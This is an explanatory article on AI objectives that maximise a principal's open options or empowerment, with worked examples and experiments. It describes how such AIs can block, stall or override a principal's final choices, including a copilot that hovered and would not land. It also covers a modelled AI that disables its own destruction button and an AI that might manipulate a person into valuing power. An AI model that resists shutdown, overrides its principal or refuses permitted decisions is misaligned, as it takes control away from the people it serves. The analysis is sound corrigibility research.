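# AI objectives that keep a principal's options open, and how they can stop the principal from committing or acting

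## Principals, corrigibility and measures of open options

An option-preserving objective is a goal or penalty that scores an artificial intelligence (AI) by how much the person it works for, or anyone at all, can still bring about. Researchers have proposed several such objectives over roughly the past two decades. They differ mathematically but share the idea that an AI that lacks information about what people want can at least leave them able to get it.

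The *principal* is the person or group whose instructions and corrections the AI should follow. The word comes from law and economics, where a principal acts through an agent. A principal may be one person with a household robot or the board of a company. Users are not always principals. If a bank runs an AI that answers customers' questions, the bank is the principal, and the AI helps the customers because the bank has told it to.

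*Corrigibility* is an AI's readiness to let its principal correct it, redirect it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating the principal. Potham and Harms (2025) argue in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* that a capable AI may lack this property because almost any final goal gives it the same few intermediate aims: to stay switched on, to keep its goal unchanged and to collect resources. This is usually called instrumental convergence. A system whose goal came out slightly wrong in training would therefore have a reason to hinder the people trying to repair it.

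### Why protect choices instead of guessing values

The more familiar plan for safe AI is to give the system good values and let it act on them. Potham and Harms doubt that anyone can build those values in beforehand, because people hold them tacitly, apply them differently from case to case and keep revising them. They also distrust the standard training methods, which reward answers based on human ratings or a written set of principles. They think these methods shape a system's surface behavior and may leave its deeper motives unchanged.

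A more cautious plan has the AI start out uncertain about what the human wants and learn it by interacting with him, which researchers call an assistance game. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this only works if the human has a true utility function (one consistent scoring of all outcomes) and the AI can identify it. Human goals change, and behaviour may not reveal which goal lies behind it. Their AI instead uses a model of how a person would act if he had one goal or another, plus a model of what leads to what in the world, and tries to keep a wide range of possible goals within his reach. It forms no beliefs about which goals he actually has. They call it a working hypothesis that such an AI would be useful as well as safe. That seems right, since they support it with proofs and arguments about small stylized situations and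 leave trials with real people to later work.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, reached a similar conclusion from robotics. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to harm a human, but to obey them a robot would need to understand "harm", a word whose meaning lawyers still dispute. A robot can more easily estimate whether a human can get past an obstacle. Salge and Polani admit that even this is not trivial, since the robot must identify the human, work out what the human can do and model what the human perceives.

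These arguments share a concern with whether mistakes can be corrected. An AI that acts on a wrong guess about its principal's values may do something nobody can undo. If it leaves the principal in charge, he can still put things right, even when the AI is wrong about much of what he wants. This matters most for an early powerful system, whose developers have had little chance to find out what it actually learned.

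A drawback of this approach is that the principal may himself choose badly or wickedly. Potham and Harms accept this and call for certified principals, audits and legal liability. They also call for technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Such limits are hard to reconcile with a design whose sole aim is to keep the principal in control, which suggests that "preserve his power to choose" may not work as a complete instruction.

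### Three families of objective

The oldest family of these measures comes from *Empowerment*, in which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a single quantity that could stand in for the many things organisms pursue. They suggested that sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person all give their owner more options. They saw the same pattern in the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players understood the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

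Counting actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same effect and one action can have different effects on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used information theory to define *empowerment* as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the resulting states as its sensors register them. This is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could pass to its own future sensors by choosing what to do. An agent that cannot affect anything it perceives has zero empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) describes empowerment as a measure of the options "available and visible" to an organism. It measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it goes on to do or whether it gets anything it wanted.

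In that early work, the agent maximized its own empowerment. Salge and Polani considered a robot that maximizes a human's empowerment instead. In one of their simulations, a laser beam bars the human's way but does not hurt the robot. If the human is close enough to use the gap the robot would make by blocking the beam with its body, his empowerment is highest when the robot stands there, so the robot would do so. It does not need to be told that the human wants to cross. The same calculation keeps the robot from standing so near the human that it gets in his way.

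Heitzig and Potham propose a similar objective with a different measure. They object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of goals and ignores human error. Their substitute, *goal-attainment power*, is roughly the logarithm of how many possible goals a person can reliably attain. They combine people's scores, giving the most weight to whoever has the least power.

The second family defines corrigibility in terms of the principal's power. Potham and Harms build on a framework that Harms published in 2024, and they make corrigibility the system's only top-level goal. By power they mean something narrower than empowerment in general, namely a designated principal's ability to understand, steer and change the AI, including its design, its goals and the consequences of its actions. In one of their examples, an AI finds a refrigerator open. It shuts the door and tells the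 principal, because he can reopen the door if he wanted it open, whereas the food would spoil irreversibly if the door had been left open by accident and the AI did nothing.

In another of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal orders the AI to throw away everything in the pantry, and the AI gives the cans that are still good to a food bank. They count this as a failure because the AI has pursued something other than the principal's power to direct it. The corrigible action is to throw the food away, even though that can't be undone. Elsewhere in the paper, they want the AI to check before obeying that it won't cause irreversible damage. These two demands can conflict when a principal clearly wants something irreversible. The paper is a research agenda, so there is no trained system whose behaviour would show how they balance.

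In the third family, the AI keeps an ordinary task, such as cleaning or fetching, and loses points for the options its actions take away. Such a penalty needs a *baseline* against which to count the losses. The baseline may be the state of the world at the start, or what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Heitzig and Potham mention two proposals of this kind. Reachability analysis, from 2018, measures which states of the world remain reachable. Attainable utility preservation, from 2020, measures how well the AI could still pursue a range of goals other than its assigned one. They criticize both for measuring from the AI's side. An action that ruined a human's prospects but left the AI's own abilities unchanged could go unpenalized.

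### Selling, deleting, borrowing, entrusting

All these objectives depend on some notion of losing an option, and everyday language lumps together several things that it helps to keep apart.

*Closing an option* means making an attainable outcome unattainable, or much harder to attain. A man who sells his house closes the option of living in it next year. The definition includes "much harder" because he might be able to buy the house back, if the new owner agrees and he can pay the price.

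An *irreversible choice* is one after which nobody can restore the earlier state or an equivalent one. Deleting a file is irreversible only if no other copy exists, so an AI has to know the circumstances as well as the act to recognize an irreversible choice.

A person makes a *commitment* when they deliberately give up some of their own later options to influence other people or their later self. For example, a borrower who signs a loan agreement gives up the option of keeping the money, and the bank would not lend it otherwise.

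*Delegation* means giving another person, body or AI the authority to decide in one's place, revocably or not. For example, a father might appoint a trustee to manage his children's inheritance. If he can dismiss the trustee, he can take back the authority to decide. If he cannot under the trust deed, the appointment is also an irreversible choice. Telling an AI to handle something is a small act of delegation, so a principal can hardly use the system without delegating some decisions.

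The main good reason for delaying some of these acts is what economists call *option value*, the value of postponing an irreversible choice because something may be learned before it is made. If the house owner expects a surveyor's report on Friday, he gains by not signing on Thursday. Once he has read the report and has nothing further to find out, waiting no longer has option value. But he can do as many things with the house on Saturday as he could on Thursday, so an objective that scores only the number of options will still favour delay.

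### When using an option ends it

People mostly want options so that they can take one of them, and taking one usually closes the others. For example, a homeowner who sells their house can no longer choose to stay in it. An AI objective that rewards keeping options open can therefore work against the principal taking one, which is when the options benefit them.

Salge and Polani illustrate the underlying logic with an agent that maintains its own empowerment. The agent may prefer a spot from which it could jump off a cliff, but it will not jump, because the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb. In their words, "it will just want to possess the option". This is sensible with cliffs, but the option to resign or marry is not worth much to a person who may hold it forever but never exercise it.

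Keeping options open does not always conflict with committing, because some commitments open more options than they close. Selling the house brings in money, which, as Klyubin and his colleagues noted, means more options. Some ways of counting options would therefore favor the sale, and the danger would then be that the AI presses an owner to sell a house he wants to live in. Goal-attainment power also gives the AI a reason to obey, because if it never carries out a certain kind of order, the human can't reach the corresponding goal and his score drops. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their AI would sometimes delay an irreversible order and ask for confirmation, since this leaves the human able to decide for longer, but that it would eventually obey. The length of the delay depends on the parameters.

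The problem takes three forms. The simplest is the *blocked choice*, in which the principal has made a decision and the AI refuses, stalls or undoes it to preserve the principal's future freedom. A short planning horizon can make this worse. Salge and Polani give the example of environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now in order to limit damage later. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead would account for the restriction but not the benefit. Shutdown is a harder case. Heitzig and Potham find that for most parameter settings in their model, the AI would disable a button that destroys it, because the human would permanently lose the power that its help provides. It would usually leave a pause button working. Potham and Harms want an AI that accepts shutdown without any resistance. The two papers share an author and a general outlook, but they differ on shutdown because Heitzig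 and Potham aim to protect what a person can achieve in the world, while Potham and Harms aim to protect the person's control over the AI.

An AI can produce an *undecided principal* without blocking any of his choices. It may keep finding him more alternatives, or keep asking whether he is sure, until he fails to settle on anything. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI maximizing empowerment in the channel-capacity sense would offer a human as many options as it could. Their own measure accounts for human error. People choose less reliably when they have very many options, so an AI maximizing this measure would stop adding more at some point.

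The remaining form, the *idle AI*, is mainly a risk when the objective penalizes closing options. Nearly every useful act closes some option. Baking a cake, for example, uses up flour that could have gone into something else. If the penalty is measured against a baseline in which the AI does nothing, then doing nothing incurs no penalty. If the designer also sets the penalty high enough relative to the reward for the task, the AI scores best by doing nothing.

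## Why a count of open options makes every final choice look like a loss

Blocked choices, undecided principals and idle AIs all come from scores that fall when an option closes and leave out what the person gains by closing it. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues defined as a channel capacity. In symbols:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the resulting state, and $p(a)$ is a probability distribution over the available actions. $I(A;S')$ is the *mutual information* between $A$ and $S'$, which is the average number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing only the resulting state. The maximum is taken over all possible distributions $p(a)$. When the agent acts several times, $A$ stands for the whole sequence. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the original definition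 in this form, as the largest mutual information between $n$ actions and the observation directly after them.

Taking the maximum keeps duplicate actions from distorting the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions, of which ninety-nine have the same effect and one has a different effect. Picking uniformly at random would nearly always produce the common effect, and the mutual information would be about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The best mixture uses the different action half the time and gives 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is right for an agent with two real choices. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about.

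### Four offers and one signature

Suppose four publishers have offered to publish a writer's novel, and a contract with any of them is final. Until he signs, his action can lead to four different outcomes, so he has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. (Counting not signing as a fifth outcome gives 2.32 bits and doesn't change the argument.) Once he has signed, every action leaves the same contract in force, so there is only one possible outcome and his empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

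Suppose an AI assistant scores his situation once per period for ten periods and adds up the scores. The total is 2 bits if he signs at the end of the first period and 20 bits if he never signs. Neither total depends on which publisher he prefers or how strongly he prefers it.

A natural repair is to have the AI care less about later periods. If each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, never signing scores

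$$2\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^9) \approx 13.0$$

while signing after the first period still scores 2. With a factor of 0.6, never signing scores about 5. Every further period without a signature adds something positive, so no discount factor above zero reverses the order. At exactly zero the AI cares only about the present period, and the two courses tie.

One can also measure empowerment over a whole stretch of time at once, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) do in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In a world without chance, this means counting the distinguishable courses that events could take. The writer has 41 of them, since he can sign with one of four publishers in one of ten periods, or never sign. That gives him 5.36 bits at the start. Waiting one period cuts the number to 37 and his empowerment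 to 5.21 bits, so this version penalizes delay slightly, but signing reduces his empowerment to zero.

The AI scores 20 bits if the writer could sign in any period but never does. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formula, the channel from the person's actions to the world includes the AI's own behaviour. If the AI were certain to tear up any contract he signed, his actions would change nothing, and an accurate calculation would give him zero bits. Blocking him outright would therefore raise the score only for an AI that leaves its own later interference out of the calculation, perhaps because it plans just one step ahead. An AI that calculates accurately would score higher by persuading him to hold off, or by finding a fifth publisher for him to consider.

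Signing a contract can also open options, as selling a house can. If one of the contracts brought introductions that left the principal with eight possible outcomes in every later period, he would have 3 bits per period after signing it, and the AI would favour that contract.

### What waiting is worth

Economists began working out how to calculate option value in the 1970s. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if developing a natural area is irreversible and more will become known about the benefits, developing it at once is worth less than the expected benefit suggests, even to a planner who does not mind risk. In the same year, Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible steps too readily. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a general theory of investment on this idea in *Investment under Uncertainty*.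 A firm that can put off an investment holds something like a financial option. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should include the option's value in the cost of investing.

Suppose the writer has only one offer left. With probability 0.7 the publisher is sound, and signing is worth 100 to him. With probability 0.3 it is about to fail and take his rights with it, and signing is worth −80. The expected value of signing now is $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 80 = 46$. If he waits one period, he can learn from the publisher's accounts whether it is sound. He will sign only if it is, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 100 = 70$ before discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 63, which is more than 46, so he should wait, but at 0.6 it is worth only 42, so he should sign now.

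If there are no accounts to wait for, he faces the same gamble one period later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed gamble is worth 41.4, so he loses value by waiting and gains nothing.

With one offer he has two possible outcomes, signed and unsigned, so the count gives him 1 bit for every period in which the choice is open:

| Case | Value of signing now | Value of waiting one period | Bits if he signs now | Bits if he waits |
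|---|---|---|---|---|
| He will learn the truth, discount 0.9 | 46 | 63 | 1 | 1.9 |
| He will learn the truth, discount 0.6 | 46 | 42 | 1 | 1.6 |
| He will learn nothing, discount 0.9 | 46 | 41.4 | 1 | 1.9 |

The value of waiting depends on the factor and on how reliable the accounts are. At a factor of 0.9, the writer should pay up to 17 for the chance to wait. Below about 0.66, he should not wait even if it costs him nothing else. If the accounts pointed the right way only four times in five, waiting at 0.9 would be worth 46.1, hardly more than signing at once. The count in bits is higher for waiting in every row because it doesn't include the gains, losses or probabilities.

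A defender of the count could answer that the AI does not know the 100, the 80 or the 0.7, and that the number of open options is a reasonable stand-in for the value of flexibility. David Kreps's 1979 theory of *preference for flexibility* helps to judge this answer. Kreps considered a person who ranks menus, meaning sets of options from which he will choose later, and asked when such a ranking fits someone who is unsure what he will want. Under his conditions, the value of a menu $M$ has the form

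$$V(M) = \sum_k \max_{x \in M} u_k(x)$$

where $k$ runs over the tastes the person may turn out to have, and $u_k(x)$ is the worth of option $x$ to him under taste $k$, with the likelihood of that taste already factored in. Adding an option to the menu never lowers its value, and so far Kreps and the count agree. But an option that would not be the best under any of these tastes adds nothing. If only one taste remains possible, the whole menu is worth exactly as much as its best item. A writer who has firmly settled on the third publisher therefore loses nothing by signing with it, although the count drops from 2 bits to 0.

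Another difference probably contributes more to the problem. Kreps's formula counts the value of the menu once, when the person chooses from it. The ten-period count adds that value again in every period in which he does not choose. Two bits might be a reasonable estimate of what a menu of four is worth to a person about whom the AI knows nothing. But adding that estimate every period treats the menu as producing new value for as long as he holds it, so the total is highest if he never signs.

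### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham's measure, goal-attainment power, brings the use of options back in. It starts from each goal the person might have. If he were pursuing that goal, how likely would he be to attain it, and how soon? For a person $h$, a goal $g$ and a state $s$, the answer is his *capability*:

$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if the game has ended without } g \\ \gamma_h \, \mathbb{E}\, C_h^{g}(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

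This is a discounted probability of attaining the goal. The factor $\gamma_h$ lies between 0 and 1, so a goal attained later counts for less. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ over the next state $s'$ takes in chance, the person's own mistakes and what the AI itself will do. His power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With that value, a person who can get any one of two outcomes for certain scores 1 bit, while a person who can try for any one of four outcomes but succeeds only half the time scores 0 bits.

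Suppose the writer can sign a contract only by having his AI file it. Let $\gamma_h$ be 0.99, and let his possible goals be the four contracts and staying unsigned. If the AI takes one period to file whichever contract he orders, his capability is 0.99 for each contract and 1 for staying unsigned, since he is already unsigned. His power is $\log_2(1 + 4 \times 0.99^2)$, about 2.3 bits. If the AI will never file a contract, his capability is 0 for all four and still 1 for staying unsigned, so his power is $\log_2(1)$, or 0 bits.

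This drop is the basis of Heitzig and Potham's claim that their AI will "eventually obey".

Channel capacity would reflect that loss too, if the AI calculated it accurately. But it doesn't measure whether people get what they want. If an AI secretly swaps the writer's orders, filing with the second publisher when he names the first and vice versa, he can still bring about the same number of outcomes, but his capability for both contracts falls to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a result like this for a related quantity, the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events. They also construct cases in which an AI maximizing empowerment gives a person vast influence over details irrelevant to any of the person's possible goals, when it could have made every one of those goals attainable. In their simulations of random environments, the measures they compared were correlated,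 but the same state scored highest on them only about half the time. They do not claim that any of these measures would be a safe objective by itself.

### Would the AI obey in the end?

The argument that the AI will eventually obey has a gap. An AI that never obeys reduces the person's power before he gives the order, but the AI has to obey after he gives it.

In a simpler version of the example, there are only two publishers, A and B. The writer has told the AI to choose A, the AI must file one of the two contracts, and then the game ends. Each final state satisfies exactly one of the writer's possible goals, so he has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of power whichever contract the AI files. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of their theory, Heitzig and Potham (2025) analyze a small game with two tasks and find that the person's power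 is the same after either.

The AI's choice of action depends only on the long-term power in the states its actions lead to. It is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, and equally likely to choose actions with equal scores. With A and B tied, the AI files each contract half the time, whatever the writer ordered. Neither paper draws this conclusion, but it follows from the formulas. This random choice also lowers the writer's power before he gives the order. If he can expect each contract only half the time, his power at that point is $\log_2(2 \times 0.5^2) = -1$ bit, against 1 bit with an obedient AI (leaving out the discount). The AI therefore scores better if it can bind itself to obey before the order comes, but once the order has come, nothing in its objective favours obeying.

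Heitzig and Potham's formal result on confirming orders does not fill this gap, because it assumes a commitment. The AI first binds itself to carry out an order once the person has confirmed it a set number of times, and afterwards it obeys because it is bound to. In their appendix, they calculate how many confirmations the AI will ask for, but they do not separately prove there that an AI without the commitment would obey. They show elsewhere that an AI facing a perfectly rational person does at least as well by binding itself when it can. So the claim seems to hold for an AI that can make binding commitments, but seems to need more argument for one that cannot.

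The result on confirming orders also assumes that the AI is perfectly impatient, meaning that its discount factor, $\gamma_r$, is zero. That is the only value at which the ten-period count stopped favouring delay. Above zero, the AI gives weight to the power the person will have later, which a final act uses up. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham write that this would make the AI ask for confirmation more often, because delay preserves that power. The person's own discount factor, $\gamma_h$, favours prompt obedience instead, since goals attained late count for less.

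How long such an AI would hold off depends on whether the penalties stop when the game ends. The long-term score adds up a penalty for every period. With one person and the other parameters set to 1, the penalty is $2^{-I}$, which is one half for a period in which he has 1 bit and 1 for a period in which he has none. Let $\gamma_r$ be 0.99. If the AI files the contract at once and the game ends, the total penalty is 1. If it waits a period first, the total is $0.5 + 0.99 = 1.49$, which is worse. So a patient AI should file at once, but only because no penalties are added after the game ends.

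A real writer goes on living under his contract. If he has 0 bits in every later period, each period of delay replaces a penalty of 1 with a smaller one, so waiting improves the AI's score. Heitzig and Potham also let time continue in their model of the button that destroys the AI. The AI would still file eventually, because a contract far in the future counts for less, but with both discount factors at 0.99, the best-scoring delay is dozens of periods. This calculation is again not theirs, and other parameters would give other delays.

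Heitzig and Potham's model of the person includes how he adapts to what he has seen the AI do, which could break the tie at the last step in favour of obedience. If the AI files the wrong contract, the principal might stop giving it orders and so attain less later. That is a good reason to obey in a long relationship, but it weakens as the relationship nears its end, and an order that ends the relationship is one of those where obedience matters most.

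The AI could also estimate what the person wants and give more likely goals more weight in the sum, which Heitzig and Potham mention as a middle way. Suppose the person's order to file contract A raises A's weight to 0.9 and leaves contract B with 0.1. Filing A then gives $\log_2 0.9$, or −0.15 bits, and filing B gives −3.3 bits, so the AI has a clear reason to follow the order. However, the AI must then guess at the person's actual goals again.

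### Asking for less power

In these examples, the person has an order to give and the AI is at worst indifferent to it. The case is harder when the person wants to end up with less power than he has now. Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated this case at length after *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) proposed human empowerment as the main objective for advanced AI.

Cannell applied instrumental convergence to people. He argued that an AI that gives them knowledge, wealth, health and influence does not need a detailed model of their values. He restated the claim in the comments, saying that as a person's discount factor approaches 1, so that the far future counts almost as much as today, the plan that maximizes their power and the plan that maximizes their true values converge.

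Several commenters replied that people want power so they can use it. Charlie Steiner thought an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would object to his spending that power on anything, and would rather persuade or rewrite him into wanting power for its own sake. Another commenter observed that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and live with the consequences, even at a cost to their empowerment, as when tourists take a submarine deep into the ocean or environmentalists have themselves tied to a tree. A third said a person may have good reasons to want limits on his own power. He may want other people to have some, know that power would corrupt his values, or prefer to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo.

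JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if a person decided to end their life after five hundred full years. Cannell answered that an AI concerned only with that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, but that by then the person might be so powerful that the AI's wishes no longer mattered. The reply was that if people must "overpower or negotiate with it" to get something they might validly want, the proposal has failed and they need a corrigible AI after all. On this view, death is only the extreme case, and the AI would also resist a small loss of power or anything else short of the maximum.

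Cannell rejected the idea that anyone would have to negotiate, replying that an AI that seeks to empower people would aim to give them choices, including power over the AI itself. He also thought that any fully successful alignment method would prevent suicide, because the wish to die comes from suffering, and most people would choose to end the suffering and live if they could. One commenter countered that euthanasia is legal in several countries and is sometimes the moral choice. Cannell did concede that his convergence claim fails for a person who wants to die.

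He had better answers for everyday cases. He argued that much of what looks like giving up power is converting it from one kind to another. The submarine tourist, for example, gives up money and gets knowledge and a story to share with friends. For real trade-offs, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, he proposed a hybrid in which the AI learns people's short-term values and uses empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

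The point about conversion seems right for many choices, and it matches the formulas' results when a signature opens new options. It applies less well to a person who gives away a fortune anonymously, or who takes a vow in order to be bound by it. The hybrid's dividing line is also awkward, because many commitments, such as marrying or having a child, are long-term.

The convergence argument also weakens when a person has to give up power to get what he values. If he values power for what it can get him, he has to do this at some point, and the plan that serves his values then differs from the plan that maximizes his power. Raising the discount factor delays that point. The two plans may well agree for a long time beforehand, but an AI that helps him for years and then obstructs the exchange has still failed him.

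Cannell also argued that human values are complicated and drift, so errors in any model of them compound, and an honest forecast has to include a very wide range of values a person might hold in future. Maximizing empowerment, he said, amounts to serving that whole range. This resembles Kreps's example of a person who does not yet know his tastes. It is a reasonable approach when the AI knows nothing about a person's future wishes, but a person who has made a decision has given the AI some evidence about them.

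The critics have the stronger argument about whether people would have to negotiate. Power over the AI helps a person who wants less only if it includes the power to order "leave me with less". In the example of the two contracts, obeying and disobeying scored the same. Here disobeying scores higher, so an AI that maximizes power has a reason to refuse, unless it has already committed to obeying or expects refusal to reduce the person's power more than obeying would.

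The commenter with the submarine example also doubted that anyone could choose the horizon well. If the AI looks only a short way ahead, it protects freedoms that hardly matter. If it looks very far ahead, it never lets its principal spend his money. Any fixed cut-off also produces odd behaviour around that date. The commenter considered giving the AI two modes, one for empowering a person and one for helping him with a particular aim, with a higher-level component to detect when he means to commit, but thought this would bring many new problems. That component would have to tell a considered decision from a slip or a passing mood, and counting his open options would not help it do so.

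## Experiments with assistants that maximize human empowerment

Researchers have built several assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment, meaning how much the person's actions determine what happens next. The early ones worked on small grids and in a video game, and a recent one suggests code to programmers. Most of them helped their users. But almost none of the tasks required users to give up options permanently, and we can't infer from success on the other tasks what happens when a user wants to do that.

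### Moving blocks without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", believed theirs was the first method of this kind to work with real users. They trained their AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward had two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

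The first part covers whatever does not depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the AI's estimate of the person's empowerment, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on that estimate.

The first test used a simulated person on a grid. Heavy blocks trapped him in a corner or in the center, and the AI could move a block to a free square beside it. The AI could see the person and the blocks but not the square he was trying to reach. To estimate his empowerment, it sampled 1,000 random sequences of events and took the logarithm of the number of different arrangements they ended in.

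Du and colleagues compared this AI with one that inferred the goal from the person's moves. The second AI kept a list of candidate squares and updated the probability of each after every step. The list held either every square or just two, and in some trials it did not include the true goal. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

| Assistant | Person in corner: success (mean steps) | Person in center: success (mean steps) |
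|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Infers the goal, two candidates, true goal listed | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximizes a cheaper stand-in for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

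Goal inference failed when the AI put a block on the person's goal square. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the AI no new evidence, so the block stayed there until time ran out. An AI that maximizes empowerment would move it, because the block restricts the person whatever his goal is. A proxy for empowerment that takes less compute sometimes blocked the goal too, but its reported failure rate was 1%, compared with 18% for goal inference.

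The empowerment method took more steps, but the table exaggerates the difference because its averages leave out failed trials. The average of 2.27 steps for goal inference in the center covers only the half of trials that succeeded.

The person in this task didn't have to give anything up. He wanted to reach a square, and more freedom of movement made every square easier to reach. A reviewer of *AvE* pointed out that in both of its test environments, increasing the number of reachable states directly improved the chance of success.

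The team agreed that empowerment alone would not suit every task, and gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel. In open space, a person who can stay put or step in four directions can reach any of 13 squares in two moves, which is 3.7 bits. In a tunnel one square wide, he can reach only 5, which is 2.3 bits. An AI that adds up these scores gets less for each step he spends inside, so it may get a higher total by keeping him out, even though blocking the entrance also puts a few squares out of his reach. The tunnel is a mild case because he can walk back out.

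### Landing with a copilot

The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires three thrusters to land a craft between two flags. People find it very hard. Du and colleagues gave the player an AI copilot that earned reward for a successful landing but could not see where the flags were. It saw the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, and it replaced an input only when it rated that input clearly worse than the best available.

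Calculating empowerment was too slow here, so the team used the stand-in. From each state, the computer simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured the variance of the craft's final positions, with high variance counting as a high degree of control. A reviewer objected that this confuses control with chance, since walking into traffic can end in many ways, while using a pedestrian crossing nearly always ends on the other side of the street. The reviewer asked what a wheelchair would do if it maximized this measure. The team accepted that the stand-in could mislead wherever some states are noisier than others.

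In simulations, Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 for the empowerment bonus and got the best results with 0.001. They tested the copilots with four artificial pilots, each flawed in a different way. A pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time landed 11.6% of its attempts alone, 8.5% with a copilot trained without the bonus and 30.7% with a copilot trained with it. The bonus also helped a pilot that did nothing and one that never used the main thruster. It made almost no difference to a pilot that kept repeating its last action (37.3% against 38.4%).

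Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.0001$).

The evidence that players felt more in control is weaker. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their control of the craft at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The only difference that remained significant was in how strongly players agreed that the copilot had made parts of the task easier. Players' comments suggested that the craft was steadier but that they had less control over its left and right thrusters.

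The same bonus could also stop the player from landing. A reviewer had suspected this because, as the craft nears its goal, more of the simulated flights end in the same place and the variance shrinks. The team confirmed that a higher weight on the bonus made the copilot concentrate more on stabilizing the craft, and that too high a weight made it override the player and hover. They had already shown this in a video accompanying the paper. The copilot blocked the player's choice to land because more outcomes were still possible in the air.

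This is why the copilot's reward included landing, even though the method is supposed to work without knowing the person's goal. The team told reviewers that a copilot rewarded only for empowerment could fail to help. So the designers built in the player's goal of landing, but not where he wanted to land.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the two parts of the reward compete. Suppose a landing adds 100 points, running out of time subtracts 100, and each step in the air has a variance of 20. Over 1,000 steps, a hovering copilot collects $1{,}000 \times 20 \times c_{\text{emp}}$ in bonuses. At a weight of 0.001, this is 20 points, less than the 200 points it loses by not landing. Above 0.01, hovering scores higher than landing immediately. If the game lasted 10,000 steps, hovering would score higher at any weight above 0.001. Discounting later rewards would reduce this effect, but a weight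 that works for a short task may still be too high for an assistant that accompanies someone for years.

Lunar Lander is the only one of these experiments in which the person's goal was a state with no options left, because landing ends the round and the craft can't take off again. The 33% success rate is therefore evidence about final choices, but it supports only a mixed design, in which a small bonus for control improves the flying and a separate reward makes landing worthwhile. Designers can supply that separate reward when everyone playing wants to land, but they can't list in advance every final act that the principal of a general assistant might want.

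### Learned estimates and a locked door

Simulating random actions does not scale well to complicated environments. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues instead had the AI learn to estimate empowerment. They used a variant called *effective empowerment*, which measures how much knowing what the person just did improves predictions of a later state of the world. One learned function scores how well a possible later state fits the present state and both parties' actions. Another does the same without the person's action. The AI's reward is the difference between the two scores.

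Unlike channel capacity, effective empowerment depends on how the person actually behaves. If he always does the same thing in a given situation, his action carries no information and his score there is zero. A writer who had made up his mind and was certain to pick the third publisher, and whose AI could predict it, would score zero for that choice before he had signed anything.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this measure and what people get out of it. For a long enough horizon,

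$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward over many possible goals and $\beta$ describes how reliably he picks better actions. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a floor under his average reward. The proof assumes that his possible goals are spread evenly and that, given unlimited time, he can reach any state. As written, the second assumption applies to the starting state. If it had to hold from every later state as well, it would rule out irreversible choices altogether. Even without that restriction, an average over all goals can go up while a person with one particular goal does worse.

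The experiments compared the new method with AvE on harder versions of the block-moving task. With two blocks, the new method learned more slowly but eventually performed about as well as AvE. With five, seven or ten blocks, it earned clearly more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

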